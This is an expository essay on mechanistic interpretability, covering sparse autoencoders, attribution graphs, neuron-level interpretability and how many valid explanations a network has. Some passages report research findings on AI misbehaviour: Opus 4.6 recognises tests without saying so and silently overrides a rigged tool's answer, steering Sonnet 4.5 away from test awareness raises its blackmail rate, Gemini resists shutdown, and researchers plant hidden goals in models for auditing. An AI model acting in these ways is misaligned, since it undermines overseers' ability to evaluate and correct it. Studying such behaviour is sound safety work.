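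The method may also reveal when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In one test, Opus 4.6 declined a chance to blackmail an engineer. It wrote nothing about being tested, but one of the method's descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, so the researchers checked whether such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and whether they became rarer when the tests were made more realistic. Both predictions held. Of 50 coding conversations from ordinary use, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

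### Why a description is not a mechanism

Many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as the reconstructions improved, so a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description.

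Researchers can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model is computing. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong about the computation, but nobody can rule out that the network represented dogs for some reason.

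Even a completely accurate description would not be a causal-mechanistic explanation, because it would cover the network's state at one token and one layer without identifying the heads and neurons that produced this state or the later ones that use it. For example, "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" leaves out every step between the plan and the word. The editing experiments show that the state affects the output, but not how. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description.

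Other methods can supply some of these steps. In one experiment, a tool for running code was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then made an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features from a sparse autoencoder influence a particular output. The graph also showed an answer computed in advance, and the model attended more strongly to this answer than to the tool's result. The graph gave part of a causal path from the sum to the reply, which the descriptions alone could not provide.

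### Precision and purpose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a good explanation as one that closes the gap between what someone's best theory leads them to expect and what actually happens. The size of the gap depends on what the person already knows and wants to understand. If a car won't start, "the battery is flat" is enough for the driver, but not for an engineer who wants to know why that model's batteries keep failing. Compression alone doesn't make a good explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original data but usually no easier to understand.

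The precision required also depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness requires activations that "closely match" those of the network, but it sets no threshold. The choice of measure also matters, as Bushnaq (2024) shows in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. When researchers replaced a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Most papers made the damage look smaller by reporting the change in prediction error on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements take more computing power as the error falls. Nanda replied that converting errors into computing power is difficult, but the same approximation can still look good or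 bad depending on the measure.

A lossy approximation may be good enough to discover that a model has a hidden goal, but not to certify that it has none, because the goal could depend on something the approximation missed. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda set a standard closer to what discovery requires. He said that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time would help, provided that other methods filled the gaps.

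These points support the pragmatic view, but not every useful tool is an explanation. A barometer, for example, is useful to sailors but does not explain storms. The purpose of an explanation determines which question it should answer and how much error is acceptable, but whether a proposed circuit meets that standard still depends on the network.

### One prediction and many steps

A circuit usually explains how a network computes one probability distribution over the next token. To write a reply, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a reply of three tokens, the probability is

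P(reply) = p(first) × p(second, given the first) × p(third, given the first two)

where every term also depends on the prompt. An AI agent does this thousands of times, and the text it reads along the way includes the output of search engines, code and other tools. The network's weights do not determine what those tools return.

Small probabilities can matter over many steps. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of taking a forbidden action at each of 100 independent steps. It then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of taking the action at least once. An explanation of why the agent almost always avoids the action at a single step could be accurate without describing what usually happens over the whole run.

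Sampling also creates a problem for attribution patching and similar methods, which rely on gradients, because the random draw of each token has no ordinary gradient. Nanda and colleagues report that this is why standard techniques often fail on models that reason at length.

People can still explain such a system by its parts and their activities if they choose larger parts, such as the network, the sampling procedure, the written reasoning and the tools. One project that Nanda and colleagues describe compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could backtrack reasonably well once it was given "Wait", but it was bad at judging when to do so. The researchers then let the base model write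 and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The experiment is the kind of recomposition Kästner and Crook recommend, although it doesn't involve a circuit in either model. The result is not model-level in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, but explanations of the network and of the larger system can complement each other. A circuit could explain why "Wait" becomes likely at a certain point, and the account of the larger system explains why that matters for solving the problem.

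### The case for persisting

A method that works on known problems may fail on new ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory's power lies in predicting what happens in novel situations. The pseudonymous writer was responding to new claims that neurons are readable after all, such as Cammarata's in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, but the argument applies equally to steering and verbalizers. The writer suggests testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Suitable material would include nonsense text, prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

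Knowing the mechanism gives people a different kind of reason to trust a prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a black-box network to an oracle, which people can believe only because of outside evidence such as its track record. Researchers rely on a steering vector in a similar way. If they knew the steps by which a model recognises tests, they could ask whether a new kind of test would change any of those steps, much as knowing about CLIP's neurons for words and images helps people anticipate its mistakes. This advantage depends on describing the mechanism correctly, and the three-step procedure for "Mary" and "John" was only partly correct.

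The results of a quick method also need to be checked against other evidence. Anthropic's researchers found several steering vectors that stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Another vector did increase misaligned behaviour, but it might have done so by removing the model's recognition of the test or by changing something else that affects blackmail. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. The 8% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of how the model would behave in real use. An account of how the model recognises tests, and how this affects its decisions, would help to establish what the vector changed.

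The pragmatists can reply that researchers can check an explanation without finding a circuit. Training data confirmed the explanation of the unexpected Russian, and a change to the prompt supported the explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Nanda and colleagues maintain that methods that look inside a model can mislead just as other methods can, and that researchers should compare evidence from several sources. This reply is good when the question is about behaviour or its origin in training, but weaker when the question is how a model used some information internally, as with the rigged tool, because many internal processes could produce the same output.

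*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also raises the worry that measuring success by performance will crowd out understanding, since research that explains a model but does not beat a simple baseline may not survive. Nanda and colleagues answer that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask others to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a similar task, and those with access to a verbalizer were better at finding the root cause of the model's misbehaviour. Such tasks reward understanding of what a model is trying to do and how it came to do it, but somebody could succeed at them without knowing which components carry the goal or how it affects the output.

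### Priorities and explanations

Much of the disagreement is about how researchers should spend their time. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they give special weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that this way of thinking steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Another replied that most progress is incremental. People on either side of this exchange could accept the same account of what explains a network's behaviour.

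The dispute about explanation is over what success at a task is evidence for. Nanda and colleagues say that their broader programme is not mechanistic interpretability, and they don't claim that subtracting a vector explains how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. But they want people to judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on practical tasks. That is a reasonable way to decide which explanations to look for but a poor test of whether an explanation is true, because a correct account of how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" might have no practical use, and a steering vector can work even if the researchers who chose it are wrong about why.

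## Whether the parts belong to the network or to the method

A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts that produce the behavior. If a car were cut into equal cubes, each cube would be a real piece of the car and would affect the cubes next to it, but a list of the cubes would not explain how the car moves, because the cuts would go through the pistons and gears. Similarly, an account of how GPT-2 predicts "Mary" has to refer to parts that GPT-2 really has.

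The attention heads in that account are fairly safe candidates, because the architecture gives each head its own weights and attention pattern. The feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in each of GPT-2's layers, are harder to divide. Their neurons are the obvious parts, but for several years most researchers believed neurons were more like the cubes, and they trained additional networks to find better parts. In October and November 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire argued that the neurons had been suitable parts all along.

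### Why neurons looked unsuitable

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things with no obvious connection. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and described a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers also rated each neuron's interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which, as Cammarata explains, meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

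The leading explanation was superposition. Even with more features than neurons, each feature can have its own direction in the space of activations, although the directions can't all be at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when features rarely occur together. The networks had to compress a list of feature values, x, into fewer numbers and then recover it:

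recovered x = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is the table of weights that compresses the list, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. With five rare features and only two numbers to store them in, the network arranged the features like the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

The features have to be rare because the network can misidentify them when they occur together. Suppose only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. Reading the two stored numbers along each of the five directions gives 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If b subtracts 0.31 from each reading and ReLU removes the negatives, 0.69 remains for the first feature and 0 for the rest. The output identifies the right feature but understates its value. If the first and third features are present together,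 the same steps give 0.31 for the second feature, which is absent, and 0 for the two that are present.

A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a large network could in principle store many more features than it has neurons. The experiment doesn't show that language models do this, because the researchers built the toy inputs out of separate, rare features.

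Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things. In the simplest, the network has no more features than neurons, but the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. The adding network whose two neurons held S + c and S − c is an example, since both neurons respond to both quantities but a rotation separates the quantities completely. Features may also be non-linear functions of the activations, or a network may compose its representations without having separate features.

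Neurons can be a poor choice of parts even if the superposition hypothesis is wrong. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The most important components accounted for the network's function more completely than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret.

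### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they represent. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, converts it into a longer list of feature activations f, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Df + d

Training adjusts the numbers in A, a, D and d. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. In the standard version, training minimises

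loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term measures reconstruction error as the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second encourages sparsity by adding up the feature activations, which penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is zero, the autoencoder can rebuild the vector almost perfectly from an unreadable mixture of features, and if it is very large, every feature stays at zero. Researchers also fix the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a feature's activation and doubling the length of its direction.

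The sparsity term rests on the idea that any one text involves only a few of the many things a network can represent. If so, the network's own features should be the best handful of directions for rebuilding an activation. In the first results, from the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found features for Arabic script and for DNA sequences, and the median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron had scored 0.

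But the loss doesn't measure how the network uses an activation. It favors short descriptions, and the shortest description need not use the network's own variables. Suppose a network adds one direction to its activations for "animal" and another, at right angles, for "dog". Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog produces both, each with a strength of 1. An autoencoder that keeps them separate has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. One that learns a single diagonal direction for "dog and animal" rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Its "animal" feature then responds to cats and horses but not to dogs, although the network represents dogs as animals.

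Researchers call this absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found it in trained language models. For instance, a feature that seemed to represent words beginning with "s" did not respond to "short", because a feature for that particular word responded instead. Readable features are also weaker evidence than they seem, because sparse autoencoders find some even in networks with random weights.

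### From features to circuits in a large model

A list of features isn't a mechanism, because it leaves out how one feature leads to another. The feed-forward neurons lie between the features of one layer and those of the next, and each neuron may mix many features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, avoids the neurons by training a network to imitate what they compute. In this network, called a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. A sparsity penalty again keeps the number of active features low.

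Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers produces a replacement model that keeps the original's attention heads. This model matches the original only roughly. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original about half the time.

To explain what the original does with one particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy. At each layer and token, they add an error term, which is the difference between the original's feed-forward output and the transcoder's. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold some rescaling factors fixed. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on this prompt. The input to any feature t is now a plain sum, apart from a constant:

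input to t = Σ (activation of s × weight from s to t)

where s stands for every earlier feature, token and error term that feeds into t. An attribution graph draws each term of the sum as an arrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature receives 5 from one earlier feature, 3 from another and 2 from error terms. Then a fifth of its input comes from something that nobody has interpreted. A full graph has far too many arrows to read, so the researchers remove those that contribute little to the answer and group features with similar meanings by hand.

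*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model likely to name a capital. Both groups feed into features that raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

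The researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself rather than on the replacement model. When they suppressed the Texas features, "Austin" became less likely. When they also turned on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, since the hypothesis "find the state, then its capital" predicts that exact answer. The result is good evidence that the model has an intermediate representation of Texas, but weaker evidence that the individual features are the model's parts. The intervention changed a whole group of features at once, and any set of directions that carried the difference between Texas and California would probably have had the same effect.

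Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even for those prompts, the graph explained only part of what the model did. For example, the attention patterns come from the original run, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended where it did.

A more basic difficulty is that the graph describes the corrected replacement rather than the original model. The error terms guarantee that the two models' outputs match, so the match is not evidence that they reach the output in the same way. The transcoder is trained to produce the right feed-forward outputs from few features. If certain sums came up very often in the training data, it could do this by learning a feature for each answer, and the graph would then show a look-up even if the original model calculated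 the answers.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this problem and checked how well the two models agree when researchers disturb their activations. They agreed better over a few layers than over many, because small differences build up. Tests on the original model, like the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", are therefore an essential part of the explanation. These tests usually cover a few large groups of features and leave most of the arrows in the graph unexamined. Bushnaq similarly points out that building circuits from ordinary sparse autoencoders requires inserting them at several layers at once, which may damage the model's predictions even more than inserting one does.

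### Whether learned features are a unique set

If autoencoders discovered parts a network already had, a larger autoencoder should find everything a smaller one does, plus what the smaller one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by moving features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others could only replace features it already had, because they represented the same information differently.

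Leask and colleagues then asked whether the features of a large autoencoder are the smallest units. They trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions, and it broke many of them down into parts. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into parts related to scientists, Germany and famous people. The larger autoencoder's features were therefore more specific but not more elementary. The features a researcher gets depend on how many the autoencoder has room for, and the method does not identify a correct size. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the purpose.

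Even at a fixed size, the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose repeated the training with different starting points. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. They concluded that such features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the network really uses.

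The instability depends partly on the type of autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a sparsity penalty. After pairing up features from different runs, it reported an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical features. Consistency is reasonable to require of a scientific instrument, but it is not enough to show that the parts belong to the network. Every run minimises the same loss, so if merging "dog" with "animal" lowers that loss, every run may merge them.

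Features need not be single directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* (2026) collects evidence that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in closed loops, and historical years along a smooth curve. Image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. A sparse autoencoder would probably represent a loop as several separate features, one for each stretch, and someone reading the list of features could easily miss that they form a circle. The whole loop is the relevant part if the network computes "three days after Friday" by moving around it.

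### The case for returning to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for moving away from neurons, some of which he helped produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector feeds into a set of neurons that mainly detect dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing its car feature in spare capacity so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

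He blames InceptionV1's unreadable last layer on design faults and weak tools. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as cars in general, which larger versions divided into particular kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, the small versions should have combined unrelated things in single neurons.

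Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect cases similar to those it already detects, and then cases similar to the new ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it arbitrary. Because the explanation is historical, it requires copies of the network saved during training. Unlike superposition, it predicts that a neuron will come to detect apparently unrelated things one after another, each connected to an earlier one.

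His most quoted figure comes from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in models of this kind combine two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, x:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first sum works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as the second sum. The neuron adds its output direction to the stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when negative. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles, and counts them separately because each can have its own job. In preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

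Cammarata says that these numbers depend on several choices. An auditor has to decide which weak activations to count, since a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. The auditor also has to decide what counts as one thing, for example whether to group closely related idioms in two languages. The tools also make mistakes. One used only the text before each activation to assess the Titanic neuron, so it missed that many of the "unrelated" activations predicted the word "boat". In smaller samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata considered only strong activations and estimated that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

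A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward layers consist of many blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to just a few of them. The researchers first set weak activations to zero, keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 8%, for each token and layer. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

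Tigges and colleagues then asked what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it on a given text and which later neurons used its output, and grouped texts with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping texts by these causes and effects improves on judging whether they look alike, because it reflects how the network treats them. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

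Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Text that another model wrote to fit the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the most demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The 95% figure is less impressive, because passages about Colorado, for example, are much easier to distinguish from random text than from passages about Utah.

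Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because its products are more credible if neurons are readable. According to Latent Space, a technology podcast, the company sells access to its interpretability tools and installs them for business customers, and raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. But the conclusion doesn't rest on Goodfire's work alone.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is a textbook case of polysemanticity, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the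 time or less.

The dispute is partly about whether to define a part's job by its input or its output. The same neuron has two jobs by the first definition and one by the second. A mechanism, as Machamer and colleagues define it, needs both input and output, and also the activity that connects them. The description "writes 'John' when the text calls for it" doesn't explain how the neuron detects two such different occasions.

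Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing a large number of them, though these neurons generally represented related concepts. In their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

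### Objections and a test on 23 models

MIT Technology Review asked several researchers about Cammarata's essay. According to a summary of the article in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts also criticises sparse autoencoders in *Methodological disaster zone*, which cites a benchmark on which they did worse than simple baselines and describes training them as more art than science. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and worried that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much.

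The article appeared three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their results, so the charge that the essay was a hunch is now somewhat weaker, but Hilton's objection is not. His figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because naming parts is only the beginning of an explanation. Someone could label every component of a car engine correctly and still not know how it runs. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

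A more specific challenge to the 2.9% figure is that it came from a single model. To see whether it holds more widely, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai, 2026) ran the test in reverse on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for every token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token passes through all of their neurons.

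In each of the four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families showed the same trend:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
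|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Cammarata's claim is about how many jobs a neuron has, so the rising number doesn't refute it. A larger model may do more with each token, and 286,000 neurons could each have one clear job. But nobody could follow an explanation with 286,000 steps for a single token. Somebody would have to group the neurons into larger units, which again raises the question of which groupings are real. The count covers everything the model does with a token, so a circuit for one task can be far smaller. inneratom-ai credits researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be sparse and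 faithful.

The group also questioned the figure for Goodfire's own model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. If its neurons are counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%. If its neurons can be removed on the same terms as the others, the model needs 12% of all active neurons to stay within the same loss limit. The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are, since a neuron in an expert that mostly receives computer code will seem to specialise in code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering procedure made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, in which routing depends much less on what the token is.

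A small rise in average loss can also hide failures on unusual texts. The published Mary and John circuit did very well on average but missed most of GPT-2's mistakes. Weak activations may matter mostly in rare cases like those. testingthewaters points out that the leading laboratories keep their models' architectures secret, so nobody outside knows whether the findings apply to those models, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some do.

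### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about labels, and a well-designed audit could resolve that part. Researchers would draw neuron poles at random from several models and decide beforehand what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to ignore. Raters who did not know the study's purpose would then judge the poles, along with sparse autoencoder features and randomly chosen directions from the same layers. If about 90% of poles still had one main job, and random directions did much worse, the result would support Cammarata's estimate. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the estimate.

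Good labels would not show that neurons are the parts a mechanistic explanation needs, because the network might compute with combinations of neurons. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with guesses based on its description. A stronger test would do this for most of the neurons in a model at once, on texts unlike those the agents used to write the descriptions, and then check whether the model still worked and still responded to interventions as before. Errors that are harmless in one neuron might add up over thousands. Researchers should run the same test on sparse autoencoder features and curved structures, with descriptions of the same total length. If single neurons did best, there would be little reason to train a second network to find the parts. If the model worked only when the descriptions covered groups of neurons, those groups would be better candidates for its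 parts, even if every neuron in them had a sensible label.

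## Whether there is one mechanism to find

Some staircase lights have a switch at each end and are on when exactly one switch is up. This function is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". One way to compute it is to check that at least one switch is up but not both. Another is to check separately whether only the first switch is up and whether only the second is up, then answer "yes" if either is true. Both procedures always give the same answer, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses.

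Looking inside the network may not settle the matter either. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, which are each 0 or 1, and four neurons:

n1 = ReLU(A − B)

n2 = ReLU(B − A)

n3 = ReLU(A + B)

n4 = ReLU(A + B − 1)

ReLU turns negative values into zero. The output is n1 + n2 + n3 − 2 × n4, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| A, B | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
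| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neurons n1 and n2 detect the cases where only one input is 1. n3 is active when at least one input is 1, and n4 only when both are. If a researcher deletes either pair and keeps the other, the network still gets every answer right. Each pair is therefore a perfectly accurate circuit, and the two circuits support different interpretations of the network.

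Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed standards. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee that explanations are identifiable.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

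Researchers trained networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

One strategy is to find the circuit first. The researchers deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still gave the right answers. They then tried to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, a function of yes-or-no values such as AND or OR. A reading passed if some boundary divided the neuron's activations as the gate required. In the main example, 85 circuits gave the right answers, with an average of about 536 passing readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

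The other strategy starts with an algorithm. The researchers wrote down two formulas for XOR and searched the same network for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both formulas fitted, and the search found 159 ways in total to assign their intermediate values to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond four did not clearly reduce it further.

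Many of these explanations differ less than one would expect from the counts. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a single circuit. Half of them read one neuron as "not both" and another as "neither", and the other half swap the two labels. Both labels fit each neuron because it responds differently to zero, one and two active inputs. Similarly, the neuron n3 above is an OR gate if the boundary is set at 0.5 and an AND gate if it is set at 1.5. "It counts the active inputs" covers both readings, which seem to conflict only because the method allows only yes-or-no variables.

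The algorithm-first results for that network have a similar weakness. Four of the 56 candidate formulas fitted. One is "at least one and not both", and another, "not (both or neither)", is the same condition in other words. The remaining two add a redundant step. The explanations do differ about location, since either of two neurons could correspond to "at least one".

The circuit-first strategy also uses a lenient test, because it checks only the outputs that remain after the deletions. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, completeness, for GPT-2, but Méloux and colleagues did not apply it. It would reject both circuits in the four-neuron network. Deleting n3 and n4 ruins the circuit they form but leaves the full network's answers unchanged.

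To see whether the problem persists in larger networks, Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the experiment provides little evidence about language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Redundancy, at least, persists in GPT-2, whose backup name movers give it more than one set of heads that can perform the same task.

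### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

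*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Causal abstraction is vulnerable too, as Sutter and colleagues showed with their theorem on unrestricted maps.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well a model could use it to pick out the words that activated the feature.

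The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, and scores fell nearly to chance.

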